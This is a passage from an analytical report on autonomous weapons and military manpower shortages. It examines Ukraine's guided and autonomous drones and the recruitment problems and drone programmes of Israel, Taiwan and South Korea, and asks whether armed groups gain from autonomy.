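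Even so, the practical effect could be large. CSIS says crews often need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine, roughly as those hit rates imply. A pilot who flies the drones one after another would therefore score more than five times as many hits in the same hours. This saves about as much pilot time as having one pilot supervise five drones, and a person still picks every target. Training is also shorter, taking between 30 minutes and a day, so a unit can replace lost pilots sooner.

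Terminal guidance could have made little difference to the war as a whole in 2024. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, so only about one in 200 had the software. If ordinary drones hit their targets 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, the 10,000 guided drones would have added about 6,000 hits to a total of roughly 300,000, or 2%. At the same rates, equipping half of all drones with the software would have tripled the total.

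Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that drones flying without a constant live link had become fairly common in Ukraine by August 2026. The share of drones that can do this matters far more than the hit rate of the best ones, but "fairly common" could mean a tenth or half.

Drones can also overcome jamming without autonomy. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, so its pilot can steer it all the way to the target. The cable limits where the drone can fly and doesn't save the pilot any time, but because this option exists, the gain from terminal guidance is smaller than a comparison with a jammed radio drone would suggest.

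### Has Ukraine used fully autonomous weapons?

CSIS found that autonomy was "not yet present" on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Its evidence runs only to the end of 2024. It also defined autonomy demandingly, as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions, but a much simpler machine can be an autonomous weapon if it picks its own targets.

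A trial in mid-2024 may have met that lower standard. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told *New Scientist* in 2026 that ten of the company's quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode". People chose the area, and the drones then cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. UNITED24 Media writes that operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

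If this is true, the drones were autonomous weapons and they killed people. But the claim rests on one manufacturer's account, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The result also doesn't suggest that Ukraine badly needed this weapon. Ten drones that performed as well as CSIS's guided ones should have scored seven or eight hits, provided there were enough targets, but these may have scored only about three. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The trial also still needed pilots to check the results, because there was no video from the attack.

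The other candidate is a series of strikes in June 2026. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column, says that Ukraine reportedly used autonomous "Hornet" drones against targets around Mariupol, on the supply routes between Russia and Crimea. It describes drones programmed to lock on to targets and strike "without human intervention". The column offers no technical evidence and doesn't say who chose the targets, so it doesn't establish that the strikes were autonomous in the sense that matters here, though they may well have been. A strike was autonomous in that sense if the drone patrolled a road and chose which trucks to hit, but not if a planner had picked a particular bridge or depot and the drone only recognised it on arrival.

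More autonomous ground weapons were on the way by then. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat put a robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired at targets with a remotely operated machine gun that had AI-assisted targeting. In August, eNCA's *Military shake-up poses little threat to Ukraine's drone revolution* (2026), an AFP story, described two prototypes controlled by onboard AI, one with a rocket launcher and one with a heavy machine gun. Some brigades were testing them, and their manufacturer was waiting for the General Staff to approve wider use.

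| Example | What people decided | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and evacuation robots, 2026 | Where to send them; no attack involved | Uncrewed, but not weapons |
| Attack near Lyptsi, December 2024 | Every movement and shot | Remotely controlled |
| Attack near Dobropillia, 2026 | Operators controlled all five machines | Remotely controlled |
| Drones with terminal guidance | Which target to hit | Partly autonomous |
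| Robot on Kinburn Spit, July 2026 | An operator controlled the gun, with AI help | Partly autonomous |
| Armed prototypes, August 2026 | Unclear; still in testing | Possibly autonomous |
| "Hornet" strikes, June 2026 | Unclear who chose the individual targets | Unproven |
| Trial near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Only the area | Autonomous, if the account is true |

Nearly all the evidence of military success in Ukraine comes from remotely controlled weapons, though terminal guidance contributes a growing share. Little of this evidence would be relevant to a treaty that banned only weapons that choose their own targets.

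### Gains that the army cannot use

ABC News reports that Ukraine has too few troops to take full advantage of what its drones achieve. A deputy commander near Pokrovsk said the battalion barely had enough people and equipment to hold its sector, and that advancing would mean greater losses. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said that without reserves a commander has few ways to turn a temporary advantage into a sustained operation. Units also rotate too rarely, so exhausted soldiers suffer more casualties.

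Drones can kill the defenders of a trench, but soldiers then have to occupy it. Ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters story from September 2026. Adding the number of machines to the number of soldiers therefore overstates Ukraine's strength in attack. It may be a fair approximation in defence, where a robot with a machine gun can stop an advance without holding a building.

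Ukraine's Third Army Corps is more optimistic and wants robots to replace around a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says that infantry now perform only 10% of the tasks they did before drones became a constant threat. But the corps is one of the best in the army, so its plans are a poor guide to what an average brigade can do. Robots also need people, including the mechanics who prepare them in the corps's workshops and the operators who control them from a command centre. A commander of another ground-robot unit told AFP that the biggest challenge was a shortage of professionally trained people. Software that let one operator run several robots would ease that shortage, even if the operator still approved every shot.

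Removing the operator is riskier on this kind of front. Kokhanovskyy said of the Chasiv Yar drones that "everything it sees will be killed", which is tolerable only where no Ukrainians are present. When a dozen soldiers hold 10 kilometres and Russian squads slip between them, there may be no clear line between the two sides. CSIS also reports that AI had trouble tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets, and both armies use camouflage. A mistake might kill one of the few infantry soldiers Ukraine has in the sector, and the shortage of soldiers that makes autonomy attractive also makes such a loss more serious.

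### Has Ukraine narrowed the gap?

Russia also uses ground robots on a large scale, as either of two conflicting Ukrainian counts shows. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reported over 3,000 hit since January, including more than 500 in August. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) put the figure at over 4,000 by late November. But the General Staff had counted only 3,213 since the full-scale invasion began in 2022. The larger figure may include robots that drones struck but did not destroy, or the same robot more than once.

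Syrskyi warned in 2025 that Russia was copying Ukraine by creating drone regiments and interceptor drones. Ukraine, in turn, needs so many supply robots largely because Russian drones have closed the roads to its trucks. Part of its robot fleet therefore only does work that trucks could do before Russia had so many drones.

CSIS says that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption considerably slows the copying of its software. This might give Ukraine a lead of months, although encryption cannot stop Russia from writing its own software.

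By the share rule from the previous section, Ukraine can gain even without a lead if it compares better with Russia in machines than in soldiers. This also holds when software makes both sides' drones more effective. In an invented example, Ukraine has 100 soldiers to Russia's 200 and drones worth 100 soldiers to Russia's 120, which gives it 38% of total strength. If terminal guidance triples the value of both sides' drones, Ukraine's share rises to 42%, even though Russia has the same software. If Russia's drones were instead worth 300 soldiers at the start, the same improvement would reduce Ukraine's share from 29% to 27%. Ukraine can therefore benefit from software that Russia also has if it has enough drones, but a short lead will not make up for having too few.

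Nobody outside the two armies can estimate these numbers with any confidence. Ukraine produced nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but that figure is only one side of the ratio.

The front line gives only indirect evidence of what machines have done for Ukraine. ABC News describes only incremental changes along it. *Ukraine's Third Army Corps Says It Halted Russian Advances* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that in June the corps said it had stabilised its 150 kilometres of the front, about an eighth of the total. This is consistent with machines having kept Ukraine in place, which is still a considerable achievement, because an army that is losing soldiers needs more machines just to maintain its position. If Ukraine's 100 soldiers in the example fell to 80 while Russia kept its 200 and added machines worth 50 soldiers, Ukraine would need machines worth 45 soldiers to keep the one-third share of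 the combined forces it had when neither side had machines.

Fedorov's measure of success was also defensive. Livingstone reports that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and that Fedorov wanted to raise the number above 200, the level at which he believed further advance would become impossible. If Ukraine reached that level, it would stop Russia but still lack the infantry to take much land back.

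Remote control probably accounts for most of this effect and terminal guidance for some of it. Full autonomy cannot have moved the front line, because its use has been limited to one reported trial and a few uncertain strikes. It is still unknown what would happen if both sides had fully autonomous weapons in quantity, or whether Ukraine would prefer that to neither side having any.

### Arguments about limits in wartime

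The Ukrainian case against limits on autonomous weapons starts with saving soldiers' lives. CSIS found broad agreement among officers and manufacturers that Ukraine must take its soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more. Eduard Trotsenko, who makes the armed prototypes, told AFP that "to save soldiers, there must be robots". Many Ukrainians seem to agree. The government dismissed Fedorov, a keen supporter of drones, in July 2026. Protesters then forced out Syrskyi, whom critics accused of failing to embrace drones and of being careless with soldiers' lives. A government that gave up weapons which kept soldiers alive would probably face a strong public backlash.

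These are good arguments for uncrewed weapons, but not specifically for autonomous ones. A Ukrainian who opposes limits on autonomy needs other arguments, such as the shortage of trained operators, jamming, or the fear that Russia will remove its own operators first.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, raises a different objection. He told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face constant pressure to defer to a machine that is faster than they are. If he is right, requiring human approval might slow Ukraine down without adding much judgment. His objection is serious when one person approves dozens of targets a minute, but much less convincing when a pilot spends several minutes looking for a truck and then marks it. Hoskins also expects a state that faces an existential threat to use any means it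 can, regardless of the law.

Ukraine's defence ministry has so far prohibited fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage, but such a ban would seem to forbid the terminal guidance that the army has been buying. Prohibiting full autonomy is consistent with Ukraine's stated support for a human role in the use of force.

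The rule also fits the long-term aim that many officers described to CSIS, which was to automate everything from intelligence gathering onwards except the decision to attack. A treaty that required a human decision for each attack would allow nearly all of that plan. It would harm Ukraine much more if it required constant control over the drone's flight, because terminal guidance would then be illegal and a jammed drone would be lost.

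Ukraine also has practical reasons to accept such a treaty, beyond the danger to its own soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, so investigators would struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful. Ukraine would benefit from such records when answering accusations about its own strikes and proving its accusations against Russia. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there was a clear need for clarity about the rules.

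However, Ukraine may be giving up less through its restraint than it seems. If CSIS is right that immature technology was the main obstacle, the ministry has been forbidding a weapon that did not yet work well, and a drone whose pilot chooses the target may still be the better weapon. The decision will be harder if software can find targets as reliably as a pilot can and Ukraine still lacks pilots. The ministry could then change its rule without asking any other government, and would have a strong reason to do so if Russian drones were already choosing their own targets.

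## Do Israel, Taiwan and South Korea have the same reasons?

Like Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan and South Korea have too few soldiers and are buying uncrewed weapons, but their shortages have different causes. Israel's army has taken on more work than its soldiers can do, Taiwan has trouble keeping its volunteers, and South Korea has a shrinking number of young men. The three countries also face different enemies and would give up different things by keeping a person in the decision to attack.

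### Israel

The Israeli army needs about 12,000 more soldiers, including some 7,500 combat troops, according to Yehoshua (2026) in *IDF needs 12,000 more soldiers as political compromises threaten Haredi recruitment efforts*. The army gave almost the same total in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis*, published the same day in November 2026 as Yehoshua's article, puts the shortage at about 15,000.

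The army is short of people even though it has grown. Before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, four battalions held the Gaza border and four held the Lebanese one. By August 2026, those two sectors alone took nearly four times as many, with 16 battalions along and inside Gaza and 15 in the north, as Yehoshua (2026) reports in *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers*.

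Reservists cover much of the shortfall. The army needed 8,000 of them a day in June, according to *IDF warns 8,000 reservists a day needed as conscription law stalls* (Yehoshua, 2026). In *'Nobody at the top really cares'* (Ben Kimon, 2026), reservists describe damage to their families and livelihoods, and commanders warn that the army could lose five battalions unless compulsory service is extended. By November the army was calling up combat soldiers who had finished their compulsory service only months earlier.

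Israel could draft more ultra-Orthodox men, or Haredim, instead of using machines. Most have long avoided service through exemptions for religious study. About 14,000 reach military age each year, and Yehoshua reasons that even if 5,000 of them study full-time, a large pool remains. The army expects only about 4,300 Haredi recruits in 2026. If 9,000 a year served for 30 months, the army would eventually have almost 12,000 more soldiers than at the current rate, which is roughly the whole shortage. It would still lack combat troops, because only about 900 of the current Haredi recruits join combat units. At that rate, the extra men would fill fewer than 3,000 of the 7,500 combat posts.

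Longer service would help too. Compulsory service for men was due to fall to 30 months in 2026, and the army wants 36, which would keep a fifth more of them in uniform at any time. A senior officer on the General Staff told Yehoshua that Israel needed a law to lengthen service, cut exemptions and reform the reserves. The officer didn't mention robots, which is unsurprising in an argument about a conscription bill, but the list suggests that the army thinks politicians could largely fix its shortage.

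Israel is also far stronger than the armed groups on its borders. Iran has about nine times Israel's population, but the two countries share no border, so Israel does not need infantry to hold off an Iranian army. Its choice of robots fits a wish to spare soldiers better than it fits military weakness. To keep crews out of streets in Gaza that may be mined, it has used remotely controlled bulldozers and old armoured personnel carriers filled with explosives, neither of which has to select its own targets.

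The Gaza border also shows the risk of replacing soldiers with machines. Before the 2023 attack, Israel relied partly on cameras and tower-mounted guns that soldiers fired from control rooms. Hamas drones dropped explosives on the towers and on communications equipment, and its fighters then overran a thinly held border. Yehoshua writes that the attack finally ended the idea of a "small and smart army". Israel had also misread the intelligence, so the guns were only part of the failure. Guns that could fire without a radio link might have kept firing longer, but would have been just as easy to bomb.

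Israel's most controversial use of AI has been in choosing targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In either case, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike. It saves intelligence analysts time but does not make up for a shortage of infantry. However, a person who approves a target in 20 seconds may have little real control over the decision.

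The Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, is still the clearest Israeli example of an autonomous weapon. It keeps pilots away from air defences, but the army isn't short of pilots. More autonomy would also require more engineers, and the Jerusalem Post article reports that engineers and programmers are leaving the army for better-paid civilian jobs.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's enemy is much stronger. China has about 60 times Taiwan's population and about 2 million people in its active forces. Taiwan has nearly 230,000, according to TaiwanPlus' *Military Headcount Up by 10,000 as Recruitment Exceeds Targets*.

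The number of young men available for conscription in Taiwan has been falling for more than a decade. It averaged 168,000 a year from 2012 to 2016 (Taipei Times, 2022). By 2023 it was below 98,000, and *Taiwan military gains 5,000 volunteers, but 'real problem' is retention* (Chung, 2026) gives a projection of under 80,000 for 2027. The Liberty Times reports a projection of 74,036 for 2031, less than half the 2012–2016 average.

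However, Taiwan's main combat units depend on volunteers rather than conscripts, and the number of volunteers fell after 2021. By June 2025, only 63% of the posts for volunteer enlisted soldiers were filled, down from 92% at the end of 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *As Tensions with China Rise, Taiwan on High Alert*. TVBS News' *Taiwan military faces critical manpower shortage* (2025) adds that the shortage affected the crews needed for new weapons.

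Then the government raised pay, and by June 2026 it had over 5,000 more volunteers than a year earlier. Chung reports that lawmakers and analysts credit the money rather than new enthusiasm for military service, and that they doubt whether the recruits will stay. They have some reason for doubt, since almost a quarter of the 52,674 volunteers who joined between 2021 and 2024 paid a penalty to leave early, according to Tang in the Taiwan Security Monitor.

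Even after this improvement, Taiwan had filled only 80% of its military posts at the end of 2025. That percentage can mislead because it also falls when the government creates posts, and TaiwanPlus reports that new budgets and projects opened about 10,000. New equipment can therefore worsen a shortage of personnel, at least until the army has trained crews to operate it.

Taiwan's drone plans have depended more on its legislature than on its need for soldiers. The cabinet proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$39 billion) over eight years, but the opposition-controlled legislature approved only NT$780 billion, as Chuang (2026) explains in *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*. In May 2026 the legislature removed the items that would have benefited Taiwanese industry and left only arms purchases, according to Liao (2026) in *Taiwan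 revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns*.

The cabinet responded in June with a separate bill for NT$210 billion of Taiwanese-made drones over six years. In August the legislature instead passed the opposition's version, which caps spending at NT$240 billion unless legislators agree to more (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). That would be about US$1.3 billion a year, but *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (Chuang, 2026) describes the framework as uncertain. In September the cabinet asked for another NT$145.7 billion for drones and missiles in 2026 (Singsit, *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles*, 2026).

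Taiwan's cabinet justified its June drone bill by citing national security and the need for a domestic supply chain (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan to draft new drone budget after defense bill cuts*). The defence ministry also plans to use technology to offset its shortage of people. Taiwan would probably want the drones even if every post were filled, because it could not recruit enough soldiers to match China's numbers.

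Most of these drones need not be autonomous. Taiwan's closest equivalent to the Harpy is the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese-built munition that homes in on radar signals. But Taiwan has two good reasons to want more autonomy. China would probably jam radio links heavily, and many of Taiwan's operators would be reservists with little practice. Reservists now train for 14 days instead of five to seven (Chung, *Too few troops, too much tech*, 2026). Their drone course still lasted only two hours in June, when the ministry agreed to review it (Focus Taiwan, *Ministry to review drone training hours for reservists*, 2026). Two hours is very little time to learn to fly a drone into a moving vehicle by hand, but it might be enough for drones with terminal guidance, which Ukrainian crews learn to use much faster than manually flown ones.

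The United States has its own plan for uncrewed weapons around Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would disrupt an invasion for about a month while the rest of the American forces got ready. Taiwan would be defended by machines it hadn't had to build or operate, but only if an American president decided to use them.

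Under the share rule, these machines could decide whether Taiwan gains from mutual arming. Across their whole armed forces, Taiwan has about one soldier for every nine of China's, so to gain, it and its allies would need more than one useful machine for every nine of China's. That may be hard, because China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could convert factories to military production.

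Geography makes the comparison harder. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which is too far for most cheap drones. China would have to bring them by ship, while Taiwan could launch its own from behind the beach. The crossing also limits how many Chinese soldiers could land, which improves the ratio of soldiers for Taiwan and so raises the ratio of machines it needs. Autonomous weapons seem most likely to help Taiwan in a short fight over the landing beaches. In a year-long blockade, China's factories would matter more.

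### South Korea

South Korea has the most severe demographic problem of the three. *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (Kim, 2025) reports that the country's forces fell from about 690,000 in the early 2000s to 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in 2025, and that the defence ministry said they were 50,000 troops short. In 2024, the average South Korean woman was expected to have 0.75 children, the lowest rate in the world.

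The worst of the shortage is still to come. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) gives the ministry's figures for 20-year-old men available to serve: 332,000 in 2019, 257,000 in 2022, a projected 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043. Kim's figure for 2025 is about 230,000, so the number should barely change until 2035 and then almost halve by 2043. Men who turn 20 in 2043 were born around 2023, so the government cannot do much now to increase their number.

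South Korea has other ways to find soldiers. It could lengthen men's service, which has fallen from 36 months in 1953 to 18 today, or conscript women, which six in ten people supported in an August 2026 poll. But President Lee Jae Myung wants to let conscripts choose between 10 months in the ranks and 36 months as better-paid non-commissioned officers. Average service would stay at 18 months only if 31% of them chose the longer term. If fewer did, South Korea would have even fewer soldiers from each year's intake.

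The South Korean army's most specific plan for replacing people is to cut the number of troops at guard posts on the border with North Korea from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, with AI-enabled surveillance doing much of the work. Defence minister Ahn Gyu-back said that keeping hundreds of thousands of troops along the fence was "physically impossible" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026), an article from the Korean news site iNews24, says that under the plan software would spot anything unusual and mobile troops would respond, so no machine would fire at anyone.

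South Korean companies have built border guns that may have been able to fire without human approval. In the 2000s Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that detected people with cameras and heat sensors, and the army tested it at the border in 2010. Some reports said it could fire without an operator's approval, which the company denied. Another manufacturer, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that its Super aEgis II turret could originally fire by itself, but that all its customers had asked for safeguards. An operator therefore had to enter a password and approve the shot. These buyers wanted fewer guards, but were willing to keep employing a person to decide when to shoot.

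South Korea's current plans combine people and robots. At an exercise in October 2026, drones laid smoke and uncrewed vehicles searched for threats and crossed obstacles before soldiers followed, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). The army formed an uncrewed combat unit in January and a squad of soldiers and robots in July to test these methods. The army says it wants to reduce soldiers' exposure to danger and make them more effective, and it presents the programme partly as a response to the shrinking supply of recruits.

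The military also wants 110,000 drones by 2029, including AI-based swarms and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack (AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026)). It plans to train 500,000 "drone warriors", ordinary troops who would learn to use a drone as they learn to use a rifle. This suggests that South Korea expects most of its drones to need an operator, at least for several years.

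Machines may also worsen South Korea's shortage of experienced people. The ministry wants officers and non-commissioned officers to make up 63% of the active force by 2040, compared with 40% now. Yang, in *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year*, reports a projection of 350,000 to 365,000 active troops by then. Even at the lower figure, South Korea would need about 220,000 officers and non-commissioned officers, about 40,000 more than it has today. It is already short of about 21,000 non-commissioned officers.

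South Korea's enemy has many more soldiers but much less money. North Korea has about 1.2 million active troops, while South Korea has about 450,000. But South Korea's defence budget is larger than the estimated North Korean economy, so it could probably compete far better in numbers of machines than in numbers of troops. If both countries had autonomous weapons, the conventional balance would therefore probably shift towards South Korea. North Korea could reduce that advantage with technology from Russia or China, and autonomous weapons would not remove the threat from its nuclear weapons.

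### Three separate motives

A small state may want autonomous weapons because it lacks soldiers, wants to avoid casualties or fears a stronger enemy. The cases of Israel, Taiwan and South Korea show that a state can have one of these motives without the others, though people often treat them as one.

| State | Too few soldiers | Wish to avoid casualties | Stronger enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Yes, but a draft law could fill much of the gap | Probably the main reason for its robots | No, apart from Iran's larger population |
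| Taiwan | Yes, though higher pay has helped | Little evidence in peacetime | Yes, and the main reason for its drones |
| South Korea | Yes, and probably the main reason | Yes, a stated aim of sending robots first | A larger army but a far smaller economy |
| Ukraine | Yes, severely | Yes | Yes |

We can separate the motives by asking what each state would do without one of them. If Israel drafted every ultra-Orthodox man, it would probably still send an unmanned bulldozer into a mined street. If South Korea had twice as many young men, it might well keep soldiers at its guard posts. Taiwan would have little use for billions of dollars' worth of drones if China renounced force.

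A treaty that required a person to decide on each attack would also affect states differently depending on their motives. A state that mainly wants to avoid casualties would lose little, because it could rely on remote control. One that mainly lacks soldiers would lose more, because it would have to keep people for those decisions. But it could still automate driving, watching and carrying, and South Korea's border plan suggests that many of the savings in personnel come from these tasks.

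A state short of soldiers also keeps some of its gain from autonomous weapons when its enemy acquires them. A robot that lets five guards do the work of 20 frees 15 people, whatever weapons North Korea has. This kind of gain can lead to deadlock, but South Korea's comes mostly from surveillance, which a weapons treaty would not restrict.

A state that fears a stronger enemy has the most to win or lose from autonomous weapons, because its gain depends on what the enemy builds. Taiwan might badly want them if China had none, yet still prefer that neither side had them. It might therefore support mutual restraint if it believed that China would comply, but it would be very reluctant to support a treaty that China ignored.

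### Great powers with too few recruits

Fear of a strong enemy explains American interest in autonomous weapons better than a shortage of recruits does. If the shortage were the main reason, a great power's interest should rise when recruiting goes badly and fall when it improves. The American army missed its 2022 target of 60,000 recruits by about 15,000, and in August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. But the Pentagon's stated reason was China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Recruiting then recovered, and the army reached its 2025 target of 61,000 recruits months early, yet the Pentagon still asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget.

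Russia is ageing too, and it has had to offer large bonuses to attract volunteers since its unpopular mobilisation of 300,000 men in 2022. But it has far more people than Ukraine and has accepted heavy losses for small gains in Donetsk, and it has still copied Ukraine's drones and ground robots. A government can therefore adopt these machines even if it is not especially reluctant to lose soldiers, because it cannot risk the enemy being the only side that has them.

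China's births have fallen below 10 million a year, but its army will still have enough young people to recruit from for a long time. Even 8 million births a year would eventually produce about 4 million young men annually, twice the size of its active force. Some analysts think China would find casualties politically damaging because so many of its soldiers are only children. That is plausible but untested, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its leaders' interest in military AI is easier to explain by their rivalry with the United States and the size of Chinese industry.

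Japan fits the theory least well. It has one of the world's oldest populations, no conscription and much experience with robots. In 2022, fewer than 4,000 people joined its Self-Defence Forces, less than half the target, according to Business Insider. Japan should therefore have been among the first to adopt armed drones, but it moved late. It waited until its 2026 budget to set aside about 100 billion yen (roughly $640 million) for a coastal defence system of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, at a time of growing concern about China. The shortage of recruits had been growing for years without leading to a similar programme.

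### Does scarcity predict adoption?

A shortage of soldiers seems to predict adoption of autonomous weapons less well than a capable industry combined with a serious threat. Turkey and Iran have large populations and conscription, yet they became major producers of armed drones. They had industries that could build the drones and conflicts in which to use them. Japan was wealthy and short of soldiers for decades and did little until it felt more threatened. Taiwan is short of soldiers, wealthy, industrialized and seriously threatened, but its legislature still delayed the funding.

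Wealth alone is a poor predictor of how early a country fields drones. Iran is much poorer than Japan, but its cheap drones were in use across the Middle East before Japan had a comparable programme. Wealth probably matters more for advanced autonomous weapons, which need good software and extensive testing, than for simple drones that fly to set coordinates.

This comparison has serious limits. It covers about ten countries, most of them known for their drones or powerful armies, so it leaves out states that are short of soldiers but bought nothing. Rich countries also tend to have low birth rates, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a shortage of soldiers from that of wealth. A better test would follow many countries over time and check whether a fall in the number of recruits led to more spending on autonomy, after accounting for income, industry and threats.

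A shortage of soldiers may still explain what a country uses its machines for. South Korea wants to automate guard duty because it takes so many people, while the American plan for the Taiwan Strait aims to stop a fleet. Most of the evidence on adoption concerns remotely controlled drones, so the Harpy, which chooses its own targets, is a better test. Its buyers do not appear to have a shortage of soldiers in common. *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China and India are the two most populous countries in the world.

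## What do armed groups gain from autonomy, and can any rule bind them?

Armed groups, meaning organised fighting forces that don't belong to a state, now use drones on several continents. Most face an enemy with more aircraft and better jammers, so they want autonomous weapons for some of the same reasons as Ukraine or Taiwan. They also give governments an argument against a treaty, because a state that gave up autonomous weapons might have to fight a group that hadn't.

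### Why a group might want autonomy

Armed groups have few trained pilots and need a long time to produce more. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), describes how separatists of the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) in northern Mali learned to fly attack drones. The group's spokesman said Ukrainians taught them in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and that they first used the drones in battle about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting armed groups in the region.

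Training also uses up drones. According to Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026), the security analyst Niccola Milnes told a conference in Morocco that groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, have no flight simulators. They lose aircraft to heat, sand and failing batteries, and each one is hard to replace. Software that could find and hit a target would reduce the need for practice.

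Pilots are also exposed, because anyone flying a drone by radio has to stay within range and transmit a signal the enemy may be able to trace. The crew of an autonomous weapon could launch it and leave. A group with ten good pilots loses a tenth of its drone force when one dies, and may need months to train a replacement.

Armed groups also have reason to want autonomy because a drone that needs no signal is immune to jamming. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), a report on Myanmar's civil war from an organisation that records political violence worldwide, found that the army had installed jammers at almost all of its major bases, some with a range of 1,000 metres. Most of the resistance groups' drones could not get past them. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones and went back to fighting on the ground.

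Finally, the parts are cheap civilian products. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned early that armed groups could turn commercial drones into autonomous weapons with freely available software. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell (2022) argued that worldwide spread would be inevitable once somebody had adapted the software. Most groups would not need engineers of their own, because they could copy the adapted software for almost nothing.

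The copied software might not work well. Ukraine has far more engineers and battlefield data than any armed group, yet in late 2024 its software still had trouble with camouflaged and fast-moving targets. But a group that didn't mind killing bystanders could tolerate much worse software than an army could, so unreliability offers civilians limited protection.

### Why remote control may be enough

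Most armed groups fly too few drones to need software that saves their pilots' time. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out 187 drone attacks between September 2023 and mid-November 2026, according to ACLED data that Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained. That is about five a month, which a handful of pilots could manage. Even if ACLED missed nine attacks in ten, JNIM would have little use for software that let each pilot fly five drones. By comparison, Ukraine's drones hit 77,000 targets in October 2025.

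Autonomy would be more useful in a large attack, when a group needs many pilots at once. In November 2024, Myanmar's resistance forces attacked an airbase and a neighbouring army base with 24 drones. ACLED reports that the operation took nearly a year to plan and that the groups lost a dozen drones in trials and in the attack. If software could replace most of the pilots, groups might be able to mount such attacks more often, though they would still have to pay for the drones.

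Many groups can also find fighters more easily than equipment. In Myanmar, the army is the side short of soldiers, because of heavy losses, desertion and a conscription law that has not produced enough recruits. ACLED concludes that drones help the army make up for this shortage. If autonomy helps whoever lacks soldiers, in Myanmar it would help the state more than the groups fighting it.

Fibre-optic drones, already used in Ukraine, also give armed groups a simpler way than autonomy to overcome jamming. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group in Lebanon, began using them against Israeli forces in March 2026. Because these drones emit no radio signal, Israel also has trouble locating their pilots. An analyst close to Hezbollah put the cost at $300 to $400 per drone (Stracquadanio, 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*). The drones still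 need experienced pilots, because clumsy flying damages the cable, but simulators have shortened the training.

Armed groups also want attacks they can claim and film. JNIM and the FLA filmed their joint assault on Malian and Russian forces in April 2026, and Hezbollah released video of its first fibre-optic attack on a tank within weeks of the war's start. A piloted drone provides this footage because its pilot needs video to steer. If a drone cuts its communications, the group may have nothing to publish unless a second drone films the attack.

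Some groups might value autonomy for its prestige. Small Wars Journal argues that the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls northern Yemen, use drones partly to look like a technologically advanced state. Such a group might well boast of having an autonomous weapon whether or not it had one, so the boast would be poor evidence.

### What five sets of groups have used

There appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of an armed group attacking people with an autonomous weapon. The evidence that armed groups use remote control instead is strong in some conflicts and patchy in others.

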